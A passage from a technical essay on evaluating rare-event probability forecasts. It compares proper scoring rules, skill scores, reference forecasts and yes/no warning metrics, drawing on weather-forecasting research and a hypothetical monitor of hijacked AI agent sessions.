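The shift ε keeps the loss finite when an estimate is zero, as a clipping floor does. At α = 2, the penalty for a zero estimate is roughly q/ε. Parulekar and Liu used ε = 3.3 × 10⁻¹³ in their main comparison at that setting, so the penalty was about 3,000 for a token with a chance of one in a billion and about 30 million for one with a chance of one in 100,000. Doubling ε would roughly halve both penalties. The choice of ε is therefore about as arbitrary as the choice of a clipping floor, although the comparison between the two leading methods changed little when they varied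 ε over four orders of magnitude.

A separate weight, q^(α − 2 − γ), multiplies each event's loss before averaging. With γ = 0, it cancels the effect of rarity, apart from a slight distortion caused by ε, so only relative error matters. With γ = 1, an event ten times rarer counts ten times as much. The weight depends on the true probability, not the estimate, so it creates no reason to misreport.

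Parulekar and Liu used the loss to compare QLD with a new method of their own, GA-AMLS, on Wu and Hilton's models and tokens. GA-AMLS approaches the rare output through a chain of intermediate steps, each fairly likely given the one before, and multiplies their probabilities together. Its estimates were centred closer to the truth but more scattered, while QLD's were usually too high. The average losses, with γ = 0, were:

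| Model | GA-AMLS, α = 1.5 | QLD, α = 1.5 | GA-AMLS, α = 2 | QLD, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 17.3 | 67.3 | 670 | 7.9 |
| 2 layers | 50.8 | 53.7 | 20,500 | 2,017 |
| 4 layers | 27.6 | 47.0 | 4,547 | 857 |

GA-AMLS had the lower loss at α = 1.5, though the two-layer result is close to a tie. At α = 2, QLD had the lower loss on all three models because it tended to overestimate and so avoided the heavier penalty for underestimation. Both comparisons used the same estimates and differed only in the assumed penalty for underestimation.

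A few tokens can determine such a result. At α = 2, the loss is 992 for a thousandfold underestimate and 5.9 for a thousandfold overestimate. In a set of 256 tokens, one such underestimate adds 3.9 to the average loss, nearly as much as QLD's average loss on several input types.

The treatment of zeros also mattered. Wu and Hilton's importance sampling methods beat QLD after the fitted correction. Without that correction, their losses on the four-layer model at α = 1.5 were 380 and 707, while QLD's was 47. Parulekar and Liu had also fixed a bug that made QLD look worse in the original study, but they report that the importance sampling estimates often collapsed to zero for the rarest tokens.

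### Are these scores better?

Parulekar and Liu argue that a loss for rare events should treat relative errors alike at every level of rarity, stay finite at zero, allow asymmetric penalties and be proper. Of the four losses they compare, only theirs meets all these conditions. But the evaluator still has to make the most important choice, the value of α.

The suggested values of α for catastrophic-risk audits are 3 to 6, for evaluators who will accept many false alarms to avoid underestimating the rarest events. At α = 6, a tenfold underestimate is penalized about 350,000 times as much as a tenfold overestimate. Even at α = 3, the penalty for an overestimate never exceeds 0.5, however large the overestimate is, which is also the penalty for a twofold underestimate. An estimator that gave a one-in-a-billion event a probability of 1 would therefore have about the same loss as one that gave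 it a probability of one in two billion. The score is still strictly proper, but it could hardly distinguish an estimator that gives useful warnings from one that always raises the alarm.

Ratio losses also require a true probability to compare the forecast with. Real outcomes are only 0 or 1, and substituting 0 for q in the Itakura-Saito formula gives the logarithm of zero. A version for single outcomes equals ln f if nothing happens and ln f + 1/f if the event occurs. Its expected value is lowest at f = q, but its variance is so high that it is almost useless. If an event occurs after a forecast of one in a million, this version adds about a million to the total, compared with 13.8 under the logarithmic score and 1 under the Brier score. A single surprise or recording error would therefore outweigh everything else in the total.

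The logarithmic score works with ordinary outcomes, but it is limited by the information they contain. In a thousand cases that each have a true probability of 0.1%, there is a 37% chance that no event occurs. All three scores then rank the forecast of 0.01% above the forecast of 0.3%. A single event reverses that order under the logarithmic and Itakura-Saito scores, while the Brier score requires two.

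Even a measured probability may be too imprecise. For an event with a one-in-a-billion chance, Wu and Hilton's 4.3 billion runs produce only about four hits, so the "true" value has a standard error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with fewer than 20 hits, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD consistently at α = 1.5 with γ = 0, but it kept its lead at the same α when they gave rarer events extra weight.

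### How far the choice of score changes the conclusion

Researchers have often reported that different proper scores rank forecasters similarly. Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, suspected this was because those researchers had tried only a few popular scores. They used a wide family of weight functions to rescore forecasts that members of the public had made about world events.

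Ten people answered the same 21 questions, and their rankings under the Brier and logarithmic scores had a correlation of only 0.15. One person, who made extreme forecasts that turned out wrong, came third under the Brier score and last under the logarithmic score. The sample is too small for the exact correlation to mean much, but the example shows that two standard scores can produce very different rankings from the same real forecasts.

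In a larger comparison, Merkle and Steyvers scored 624 people, each of whom had answered at least eight questions, against the crowd's average forecast on the same questions. The crowd did better than 519 of them (83%) under the Brier score, but better than only 333 (53%) under a score that put most of its weight on low probabilities. The crowd was good at predicting that things would stay as they were, and it scored very badly under the second score when they changed. Merkle and Steyvers do not recommend that score for general use, partly because it gives almost equal scores to all forecasts between 70% and 100%. They call such a score "practically non-strict", and the Shifted-Power Bregman loss at high α has the same weakness.

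They suggest first deciding how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss, then choosing a weight function centred on the threshold that this ratio implies. When that threshold was between 20% and 80%, the remaining details made little difference to their results. At more extreme thresholds, the conclusions varied more from one score to another. A threshold of 0.1% is far outside the 20% to 80% range. An evaluator who cares about thresholds that low should fix the weights before seeing the forecasts, and check whether the ranking holds under other equally defensible weights.

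## The reference forecast and the choice of cases

A perfect forecast scores 0 under both the Brier and the logarithmic score, so the skill score formula given earlier shrinks to

skill = 1 − S / S_ref,

where S is the forecaster's average score and S_ref is the reference's. Atmospheric scientists adopted this form because some places and seasons are easier to forecast than others, as Gneiting and Raftery (2005) explain in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. The Australian weather research body CAWCR describes skill as the gain in accuracy "due purely to the 'smarts' of the forecast system". But a skill score can also rise because the reference is weak, or because the evaluator has mixed risky cases with safe ones.

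### One monitor against five references

The table shows scores for two versions of the invented monitor from earlier. The reliable version assigns each alert its true probability of 7.4%, while the overconfident version assigns each alert 15%.

| Reference forecast | Its Brier score | Skill, reliable version | Skill, overconfident version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (0.1%) | 0.000999 | 5.8% | −0.4% |
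| Never (0%) | 0.001000 | 5.9% | −0.3% |
| Previous model's rate (say 1%) | 0.001080 | 12.9% | 7.2% |
| Persistence | 0.001998 | 52.9% | 49.8% |
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 99.6% | 99.6% |

Compared with a constant 50% forecast, both versions look nearly perfect, and so would almost any forecaster who gave low numbers. Nobody who knows anything about hijackings would forecast 50% for a randomly chosen session, though it is a sensible way to express ignorance about a coin flip.

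Persistence means forecasting that the next case will turn out like the last one. After a hijacked session it forecasts a 100% chance of hijacking, and after an innocent one 0%. If hijackings occur independently, persistence makes two errors for nearly every hijacking, first missing it and then wrongly forecasting another. Its Brier score is 2π(1 − π), twice the score from always forecasting the base rate, so both versions of the monitor seem to remove about half of the error when compared with persistence.

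The previous model's failure rate is the same idea applied to a rate, and a developer may have nothing better before release. In the table, the overconfident monitor has positive skill against the old rate of 1% and negative skill against the new rate of 0.1%. Someone who gave 0.1% to every session, without telling any two sessions apart, would have a skill of 7.5% against the old rate and so beat the overconfident monitor. That is real foresight if the question was how often the new model would fail. If the question was which sessions to check, it is worth nothing. (How scores behave when the base rate itself moves is a separate problem, which comes later.)

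No neutral reference would settle such disputes. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, call a score equitable if all unskilled forecasts of a certain type, such as all constant ones, have the same expected score. They prove that no strictly proper score that averages over separate cases can be equitable, because a strictly proper score must give the constant forecast π a better long-run result than any other constant. So a forecasting system can have negative skill against the long-run frequency and positive skill against random probabilities. Jolliffe and Stephenson suggest either requiring a forecaster to beat the best of all unskilled forecasts or dropping the word "skill" and just reporting the scores.

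### "Never" as a reference

If the base rate is π, a forecast of "never" has a Brier score of π, and a forecast of the base rate has a score of π(1 − π). The skill of "never" against the base rate is therefore −π/(1 − π), which is −0.1% when the base rate is 0.1%. That difference is too small to detect on most real data sets.

Under the logarithmic score, a forecast of "never" has a perfect score of 0 until the first event, so it beats a forecast of the base rate. The first event gives "never" an infinite penalty but adds only a finite one to the base-rate forecast. With a base rate of 0.1%, there is an even chance that an event occurs within 693 cases.

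A reference forecast of "never" is therefore useless for the logarithmic score. Before the first event, S_ref is zero and the skill formula divides by zero. Afterwards, S_ref is infinite, and everyone who avoided a forecast of zero gets a skill of 1.

### The frequency in the test sample

Evaluators often lack a long record of the event, so they use its frequency in the test cases as the reference forecast. No forecaster could have known that frequency in advance. Under any proper score, it also scores at least as well on those cases as any other constant forecast.

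This hindsight can matter when there are few events. Suppose that 1,000 cases each have a true probability of 0.1% and that three events occur, where one was expected. A forecaster who gave exactly 0.1% every time has an average logarithmic score of 0.0217. Forecasting the sample frequency of 0.3% every time scores 0.0204, so the forecaster's skill is −6.4% despite having given the true probability. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, warn of this effect in small samples and recommend estimating the reference from independent data, or at least keeping the cases that define it apart from those being scored.

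Using the sample frequency as the reference forecast also makes the skill score improper. Gneiting and Raftery note that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. Jolliffe and Stephenson attribute the Brier skill score's impropriety to its denominator. The skill score stays proper if S_ref is a constant computed from other data. But when S_ref is computed from the test sample, it changes with the outcomes, and the skill score approaches propriety only as the sample grows very large.

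For rare events, a "large" sample must contain many events, not just many cases. Suppose a forecaster believes that every case has a 0.1% chance and must give the same forecast each time. The evaluator discards any sample without an event, because S_ref would be zero. With 1,000 cases, the forecast with the best expected skill is about 0.13%. With 10,000 cases it is about 0.088%, and with 100,000 cases it is 0.099%, close to what the forecaster believes. Discarding samples without events favours higher forecasts, while the small S_ref in samples with few events magnifies the penalty for forecasting too high. The gain from misreporting is tiny in each case, so the practical harm is more that the score measures skill slightly inaccurately than that it tempts forecasters to lie.

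### Stronger references

Hijackings may also come in runs, for instance when one attacker targets many sessions in an afternoon. Persistence then becomes a serious rival. If ρ is the correlation between one outcome and the next, the Brier scores are:

- base rate: π(1 − π)
- persistence: 2π(1 − π)(1 − ρ)
- a mixture with weight ρ on the last outcome and 1 − ρ on the base rate: π(1 − π)(1 − ρ²)

Persistence beats the base rate when ρ is above 0.5. The mixture beats both whenever ρ is between 0 and 1. At ρ = 0.5 and a base rate of 0.1%, the mixture forecasts about 50% after a hijacked session and 0.05% after one that was not hijacked. These are the true probabilities given only the last outcome.

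When ρ = 0.5, a monitor whose Brier score is 30% lower than the base rate's has a skill of 30% against both the base rate and persistence, since those two have the same score. Its skill against the mixture is only 1 − 0.70/0.75, or 6.7%, because the mixture gets most of the same improvement from the previous session's outcome.

Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, pointed out that evaluators had hardly used the combination as a reference forecast. ("Climatology" is the meteorologists' word for the long-run frequency.) Forecasters generally agreed that the reference should be the most accurate naive method, and researchers had known for some thirty years that the combination was more accurate than either climatology or persistence alone. Murphy expected the skill scores of many operational weather forecasts to fall if evaluators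 used the combination.

The same reasoning suggests that the reference for AI incidents should be the forecast the developer would have made without the new system. If the developer already knows the previous model's failure rate and the riskiest kinds of session, a reference that leaves these out will overstate how much the new system adds.

### What a skill percentage means

Brier skill is easy to misread even when the reference forecast is good. The reliable monitor catches 80% of hijackings, yet its Brier skill is 5.8%. A skill of 100% would require a forecast of exactly 0% or 100% for every session, always correct, so a skill of 5.8% doesn't mean that the monitor can be improved by the remaining 94%. If the session logs contain no further clues, no monitor can do better.

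This is Wheatcroft's main criticism of skill scores for probability forecasts. A better measure would divide the forecaster's improvement by the improvement that the true probabilities would bring. He notes that nobody expects to have those probabilities in practice, though researchers can measure them in simulated worlds.

Wheatcroft also shows that the ratio is biased in small samples. In his simplest example, two systems predict a number with independent, normally distributed errors and are equally accurate by design. The expected skill of one against the other should be zero, but for N cases it is −2/(N − 2), which is −25% for ten cases and about −2% for a hundred. The bias arises because the ratio divides by a reference score that also varies by chance. In simulations with probability forecasts, he found the same kind of bias under the Brier and logarithmic scores, but none in the plain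 difference S_ref − S. Significance tests based on the ratio would therefore tend to favour the reference too often.

He recommends reporting the difference. For the logarithmic score, the difference has a clear meaning as the average amount of information gained over the reference, which the percentage alone does not show. For the reliable monitor, it is 0.0032 nats per session, or about 3.2 nats per hijacking. For the Brier score, the difference is 0.000058, which does not seem more intuitive than 5.8%. Printing both scores along with the skill lets a reader recover either the difference or the percentage.

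The percentage also depends heavily on the underlying score. The same reliable forecasts have a Brier skill of 5.8% and a logarithmic skill of 40% against the base rate. Wheatcroft points out that skill scores built on different measures cannot be compared, even though they share a scale.

### Winkler's baseline-adjusted score

Robert Winkler tried to build the reference forecast into the score itself in *Evaluating Probabilities* (1994). Under the usual proper scores, a perfectly reliable forecaster has the worst expected score when forecasting 50%, whatever the base rate. Where the usual probability is 0.1%, a reliable forecast of 7.4% is very informative, but its expected Brier score is 0.069, far worse than the 0.001 for a routine forecast of 0.1%. Winkler's asymmetric scores put the worst expected score at a chosen baseline c instead of at 50%.

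Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, give the logarithmic version. Let L(f) be the ordinary logarithmic penalty for forecast f, given what happened. Then

score = (L(c) − L(f)) / D,

where D = −ln c if f is above the baseline, and D = −ln(1 − c) if it is not. Higher is better. A forecast equal to the baseline scores 0, and a correct forecast of 0% or 100% scores 1.

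This resembles a skill score, but it stays proper when c comes from outside the test sample. The divisor depends on whether the forecast is above or below c, not on the outcome. If a forecaster believes the probability is above c, any forecast below c has a negative expected score, and the honest forecast has the highest expected score among those above c. The same reasoning applies, with the sides reversed, if the forecaster believes the probability is below c.

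Lichtendahl and colleagues applied the asymmetric score to forecasts of mortgage defaults (base rate 8.5%) and defective used cars (base rate 12.3%). For the cars, a plain average of three models had a slightly worse ordinary logarithmic score than the best single model (0.2966 against 0.2946, where lower is better) but a better asymmetric score (0.172 against 0.169, where higher is better). So the adjustment can change how forecasts rank as well as the scale of their scores.

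The two divisors differ far more when events are very rare. On the used cars they differ by a factor of 16, so the score magnifies gains and losses from forecasts below the baseline 16 times as much as those from forecasts above it. With a baseline of 0.1%, the factor is about 6,900. The reliable monitor then has an average score of 0.47, nearly all of it from sessions without an alert. A hijacking that the monitor flagged adds 0.62 to the total, and one that it missed subtracts about 1,600, so one missed catastrophe could outweigh everything else in the total. Winkler tested a quadratic version on a large set of precipitation forecasts from the US National Weather Service, where both outcomes are common.

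### False skill from mixed groups

The reference forecasts so far either gave every case the same number or followed the latest outcome. A different problem arises when the cases fall into groups with different base rates.

Hamill and Juras imagined a planet with two small islands where forecasters can do no better than state each island's long-run distribution of temperatures. They drew each day's temperature from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on α for one island and on −α for the other. They drew the forecasts from the same curves, independently of the weather. The event to be forecast was a temperature above zero. They simulated 40,000 days for each island and each value of α.

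No forecast contained any information about a particular day, so the skill should have been zero. It was zero when the islands had the same climate, but three standard skill scores, including the Brier skill score, rose as the climates moved apart. With α = 1, the temperature is above zero on 84% of days on the warm island and 16% on the cold one. Forecasting the pooled frequency of 50% every day gives a Brier score of 0.25, while forecasting each island's own frequency gives 0.133, so the Brier skill score is 47%.

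The same thing happens with rare events. Suppose half of a developer's sessions involve agents that read outside email, and attackers hijack 5% of those sessions. The other half involve agents without such access, and attackers hijack 0.1% of them. A forecaster who knows only which kind of agent is running gives each session a 5% or 0.1% chance of being hijacked.

| | Email agents | Other agents | Pooled |
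|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 5% | 0.1% | 2.55% |
| Brier score of the forecasts | 0.0475 | 0.000999 | 0.02425 |
| Brier score of the group's or pool's own frequency | 0.0475 | 0.000999 | 0.02485 |
| Brier skill | 0 | 0 | 2.4% |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

AUROC, the area under the curve of hit rate against false-alarm rate, is the chance that a randomly chosen event got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen non-event, with ties counting as half. Here 98% of the hijackings and 49% of the innocent sessions involve email agents. The area is (1 + 0.980 − 0.487)/2, or 0.75, although the forecaster does no better than chance within each group. The logarithmic skill against the pooled frequency is 13%.

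A forecaster who knows only the type of each question gains even more skill against the pooled frequency when the events are less rare. In Paleka and colleagues' example of a benchmark that mixes base rates of 50% and 5%, such a forecaster would have a Brier skill of 25%.

Hamill and Juras also found the effect in real forecasts. They scored 25 years of January and February rainfall forecasts for the contiguous United States, counting more than 5 mm in a day as the event. They used the equitable threat score, a measure for yes/no forecasts on which random warnings should get zero. The score was 0.415 when they put all the places in one table, but about 0.28 when they sorted the places into six groups by how often such rain falls, scored each group and averaged the results.

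Whether the extra skill is false depends on what the forecast's users already know. Hamill and Juras call the skill unexpected because every islander already knows the local climate. Similarly, a developer knows which agents can read email, so a monitor should get credit only for what it adds to that knowledge. If nobody had yet found out which agents are risky, people would learn something valuable from the forecaster, and the pooled reference would be the fair one.

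### Group-specific references and their weights

The remedy is to compare each case with the frequency of its own group. In the example of the two kinds of agent, S_ref then equals the forecaster's score, 0.02425, so the skill is correctly zero.

This still leaves open how much each group counts. A second forecaster might predict every hijacking among the ordinary agents perfectly but know only the base rate for the email agents. Against group-specific references, that forecaster's overall Brier skill is 2.1%, because the email agents account for 98% of S_ref. Hamill and Juras demonstrated the problem with a second pair of islands, where forecasts were worthless on the first and good on the second. When the event was about equally rare on both, at 2 to 3% of days, the pooled equitable threat score was 0.19, roughly midway between the islands' own scores of 0 and 0.42. When they raised the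 event's frequency on the second island to 26% of days, that island's own score rose to 0.53 and the pooled score rose to 0.50, so the first island had little effect on the pooled score.

Alternatively, one can calculate a separate skill score for each group and average the scores, weighted by the number of cases in each group. The forecaster who is perfect on the ordinary agents then gets 50%. This seems closer to what most people want from a summary of skill, but the average can be unstable because the score for the rarer group may rest on one or two events. Hamill and Juras concede that such averages may be sensitive to outliers. When each group has only a few events, it is better to report each group's score and number of events separately than to combine the scores.

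The groups also shouldn't be too fine, because finer groups contain fewer events, until each group's sample frequency is just a record of what happened. For the rainfall data, using more than six groups made little difference. Hamill and Juras also suggest redefining the event so that it is equally common everywhere, for example as a temperature in the top tenth for that place. They admit that this may not answer the original question, and for catastrophes it plainly would not, because the worst tenth of a safe model's replies may be harmless. Finally, they recommend a quick check before scoring any real forecaster, which is to score the group frequencies as if they were forecasts and confirm that their skill is zero.

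### Scoring only the disasters

An evaluator who cares about catastrophes may want to judge forecasters only on the cases where disaster struck. The public often does this. After the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, newspapers celebrated the economists who had predicted it. Six Italian scientists and an official had not warned the public about the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people, and a court convicted them of manslaughter in 2012. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

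Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that if evaluators look only at cases in which a catastrophe occurred, always predicting catastrophe becomes a good strategy. For a yes/no event, a forecaster who says 100% every day gets a perfect Brier score of 0 on the days when the event occurs, while one who correctly says 0.1% every day gets 0.998, nearly the worst score possible.

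The problem does not need such a crude strategy. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes of a quantity that is partly predictable. One forecaster knew everything that could be known in advance, a second knew only the long-run distribution, and an "extremist" had the first forecaster's knowledge but always added 2.5 standard deviations to the prediction. These are their mean squared errors:

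| Forecaster | All outcomes | Largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Fully informed | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Long-run distribution only | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist scored by far the worst overall but the best on the extreme cases. The ranking flipped in the same way when the three forecasters gave full probability distributions and were scored with proper scoring rules. When the quantities were more predictable, the informed forecaster scored best even on the extreme cases, so the danger of judging forecasters only on those cases is greatest when the quantity is hardest to forecast.

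Lerch and colleagues found an equally odd result in real data when they compared four models of US inflation from 1985 to 2011. When they kept only the quarters with very high inflation, about a tenth of the total, all four models appeared better at forecasting a year ahead than at forecasting the current quarter.

Giving events extra weight, instead of dropping the other cases, causes a milder form of the same problem. Let each event count w times as much as a non-event. A forecaster who believes the probability is q then gets the best expected score by reporting

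wq / (wq + 1 − q).

If q is 0.1% and the score weights events a thousand times as heavily as non-events, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting about 50%. The evaluator meant the weighting to emphasise catastrophes, but it rewards forecasters for overstating their probability by a factor of about 500.

Milder forms of selecting cases by their outcome are easy to overlook. When Williams and colleagues compared methods for predicting whether misbehaviour would become more or less common, they counted only types of misbehaviour whose rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This is a fair test of whether a method predicts the direction of change, but it cannot reveal whether the method also predicts large changes where none follow.

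### Which selections are safe

Grouping cases by the forecast is the right way to check one forecaster's reliability, which is why Lerch and colleagues contrast it with grouping by outcome. But grouping by the forecast opens other loopholes in a contest between two forecasters. Taggart (2021) illustrates them with an example about heavy rain in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*.

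With probability forecasts, suppose the evaluator compares two forecasters only on cases where at least one of them said 1% or more. In one case, the second forecaster sees that the first has said 0.1%, but believes the probability is 0.8%. If the second honestly reports 0.8%, the case doesn't count. If the second says 1% instead, the case counts and the second expects to win it, because 1% is only 0.2 percentage points from the probability it believes, while the first's forecast is 0.7 points away. If the evaluator instead counts only cases where the first forecaster said 1% or more, the second can't affect which cases count, but the first can avoid all comparison by always staying below 1%.

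The selection is safe if it uses facts that were available before the outcome and that neither forecaster controls, such as whether an agent could read email. The score must then include every selected case, whatever its outcome.

### Weighted scores and the yes/no event

Statisticians have developed proper scoring rules that emphasise extremes, but these work best when the forecast concerns a quantity. Suppose forecasters state a full distribution for the number of people an epidemic will kill. For any number z, the distribution implies a probability that the toll will be at or below z, and the Brier score can grade that probability. Adding up the Brier scores over all values of z gives the continuous ranked probability score. An evaluator who cares about catastrophes can give more weight to values of z above 100,000. The score remains proper because the weight on each z is the same whatever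 the actual toll.

In the simulation with the extremist, when all the weight was on the region of the top 5%, the informed forecaster scored 0.018, the long-run distribution 0.019 and the extremist 0.575, where lower is better. The scores included all 10,000 cases, even those in which nothing extreme happened, so false alarms worsened the extremist's score.

For a bare yes/no event, the weights have almost nothing to work on. Lerch and colleagues discuss three weighted scores, and each collapses when the only outcomes are 0 and 1 and all the weight goes to the event:

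- The threshold-weighted version of the continuous ranked probability score becomes a constant times the ordinary Brier score.
- The censored likelihood score, which applies the logarithmic score inside the region of interest and lumps everything outside it together, becomes the ordinary logarithmic score.
- The conditional likelihood score, which grades only the shape of the distribution inside the region, becomes zero for every forecast, because a single point has no shape.

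Asking for a death toll or a number of hijacked sessions instead of a yes or no therefore gives the evaluator more information, but it does not make up for missing events. Lerch and colleagues tested whether weighted scores were better than unweighted ones at identifying the superior of two forecasts from 100 observations, and found no consistent advantage. When the truth had a heavy tail and no observation reached the weighted region, the forecast that gave that region the lower probability got the better weighted score. Under a score that concentrates on catastrophes, the forecaster who gives them a lower probability will therefore do better until one occurs.

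For a yes/no event, an evaluator can still weight the thresholds at which people act, as in the weight functions of the previous section. Taggart uses such weights to split a score into parts that are each proper. Splitting the Brier score at 0.1% gives one part for people who act at lower probabilities and another for people who act at higher ones. The lower part is equivalent to capping every forecast at 0.1% before scoring it, so it gives forecasts of 1% and 100% the same score.

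This split separates the two wrong forecasts compared earlier, 0.01% and 0.3%, for a true probability of 0.1%. The excess loss of the 0.01% forecast falls entirely in the lower part. The excess loss of the 0.3% forecast is about five times as large and falls entirely in the upper part. An evaluator who weights the lower part more than about five times as heavily as the upper part would therefore prefer the 0.3% forecast.

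## Skill scores for yes/no warnings

Scores for yes/no warnings use only the four counts in the two-by-two table: hits (a), false alarms (b), misses (c) and correct rejections (d). The total number of cases is n. In Finley's table, a = 28, b = 72, c = 23 and d = 2,680.

### Six scores for Finley

The critical success index (CSI), which Gilbert proposed in 1884, leaves out correct rejections, so thousands of quiet days cannot inflate it. F1, the usual choice in machine learning, is the harmonic mean of precision and hit rate. It equals 2 × CSI / (1 + CSI), so the two scores always rank forecasters in the same order.

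Gilbert's other proposal, now called the Gilbert skill score or equitable threat score, subtracts the number of hits expected from random warnings. A forecaster who issued Finley's 100 warnings at random would expect r = 100 × 51 / 2,803 = 1.8 hits. The Heidke skill score is the skill score for proportion correct, with the same random warnings as its reference. Doolittle described it in 1888 and dismissed it as having no scientific value. The formula that converts the critical success index to F1 also converts the Gilbert score to the Heidke score.

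The Peirce skill score is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, H − F. Peirce imagined that an infallible prophet makes a fraction i of the predictions and a man ignorant of the future makes the rest. If the ignorant man warns at random, H − F equals i. Finley's record matches that of someone who knows the answer 52% of the time and otherwise guesses.

The odds ratio compares the odds of a warning when a tornado came (28 to 23) with the odds of a warning when none came (72 to 2,680).

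| Score | Formula | Finley |
|---|---|---|
| Critical success index | a / (a + b + c) | 0.23 |
| F1 | 2a / (2a + b + c) | 0.37 |
| Gilbert | (a − r) / (a + b + c − r), r = (a + b)(a + c)/n | 0.22 |
| Heidke | 2(ad − bc) / [(a + b)(b + d) + (a + c)(c + d)] | 0.36 |
| Peirce | a/(a + c) − b/(b + d) | 0.52 |
| Odds ratio | ad / bc | 45 |

The odds ratio is easy to misread. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados* explains it as odds of 45 to 1 that a tornado forecast would be a hit rather than a false alarm, but the actual odds were 28 to 72.

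Finley's Peirce score is higher than his Heidke score because he had more false alarms than misses. Stephenson, Casati and colleagues (2008) point out in *The extreme dependency score* that the two scores are equal for anyone who warns exactly as often as the event occurs.

### Dependence on the base rate

Ferro and Stephenson call a measure base-rate independent if it can be written using only H and F. The Peirce score and the odds ratio, which equals H(1 − F) / (F(1 − H)), meet this definition, but the other four measures do not. The table shows all six at three base rates for the invented monitor from earlier, which flags 80% of hijacked sessions and 1% of innocent ones.

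| Score | π = 50% | π = 1% | π = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical success index | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| F1 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Gilbert | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| Heidke | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Peirce | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Odds ratio | 396 | 396 | 396 |

The monitor is the same in every column. Its critical success index falls by a factor of eleven only because there are more innocent sessions, and so more false alarms, for every hijacking. Ferro and Stephenson object to such measures because a forecaster has no control over how many events occur. If the score falls from one year to the next, the score alone doesn't show whether the system got worse or attackers became less active.

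Scores that depend on the base rate are still valid, because a security team that has to work through the alerts is worse off at a base rate of 0.1% than at 50%.

### Degeneration

A score degenerates if, as the event becomes rarer, it approaches the same trivial value, such as 0 or 1, for almost every forecasting system. This can happen even to a base-rate independent measure, because H and F usually change as the event becomes rarer.

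Stephenson and colleagues studied 6,266 UK Met Office forecasts of six-hour rainfall at Eskdalemuir in Scotland, made between 1998 and 2003. They raised the amount of rain that counted as an event, and adjusted the forecasts so that warnings stayed as frequent as events. As events became rarer, the hit rate fell roughly in proportion to π^0.21, where π is the base rate. The hit rate of random warnings would have fallen much faster, in proportion to π itself.

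Suppose a forecaster issues B warnings for every event. The table gives an approximation of each score for rare events, then exact values for a forecaster with B = 1 and a hit rate of π^0.25. As π shrinks, this hit rate falls slightly faster than the Met Office's did.

| Score | When events are rare | π = 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical success index | H / (1 + B − H) | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
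| F1 | 2H / (1 + B) | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Gilbert | H / (1 + B − H) | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Heidke | 2H / (1 + B) | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Peirce | H | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Odds ratio | H / (π(B − H)(1 − H)) | 25 | 66 | 263 | 1,234 | ∞ |

The Peirce score and the odds ratio are both base-rate independent, yet here the Peirce score falls towards zero while the odds ratio grows without limit. In 2004, Göber and colleagues found this contradiction in rainfall forecasts. They relied on the odds ratio and concluded that heavy rain has clearer precursors than light rain. But Stephenson and colleagues show that the two measures diverge in this way for any forecaster whose hit rate falls more slowly than the base rate, so the rise in the odds ratio is weak evidence that extreme events are easier to forecast.

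Ferro and Stephenson attribute degeneration to the difficulty of maintaining the same performance on rarer events. If the hit rate levelled off above zero and B stayed finite as events became rarer, every score in the table except the odds ratio would settle at a useful value. Stephenson and colleagues knew of no weather forecasting system that had achieved this.

The two faults therefore need different remedies. Writing a score in terms of H and F removes its dependence on the base rate, but the score can still mislead an evaluator who compares events of different rarity. For example, a detector might have a Peirce score of 0.5 for ordinary policy violations and 0.1 for catastrophic ones. That drop alone does not show that the detector is unusually bad at detecting catastrophic violations, because a good detector's score may drop just as much.

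### Ebert and Milne's case for the Peirce score

Ebert and Milne argue that only one skill score in the forecasting literature is adequate for rare and severe events. They set three requirements.

**Correcting for chance.** Random warnings should get the same score in every situation. The Gilbert, Heidke and Peirce scores always give them zero, but their critical success index varies. Issuing Finley's 100 warnings at random scores 0.01, while predicting coin flips by flipping another coin scores 0.33. Finley's 0.23 is therefore far better than chance for his forecasts, but would be worse than chance for coin flips. F1 has the same defect.

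Ebert and Milne judge skill scores by their direction of fit, an idea they borrow from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. If a shopper's basket doesn't match his shopping list, the mistake is in the basket, but if a detective recording what he buys writes down the wrong items, the mistake is in the detective's list. A forecaster is like the detective and has to match warnings to the world. A skill score should therefore measure what share of events and non-events the forecaster got right, as H and F do. Precision measures what share of the warnings came true, which Ebert and Milne consider the wrong direction of fit, so they reject F1 for including it.

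Critics call the Heidke score incoherent in how it treats a perfect forecaster. It counts that forecaster as correct on every occasion, but subtracts the successes that someone issuing 100 warnings would get by chance, even though a perfect forecaster would have issued only 51.

A miss should count for more than a false alarm. Ebert and Milne compare two forecasters who each have 5 hits and 500 correct rejections. One has 5 false alarms and 1 miss, and the other has 1 false alarm and 5 misses. The Peirce score is higher for the forecaster with fewer misses (0.82 versus 0.50), while the Heidke score is 0.62 for both.

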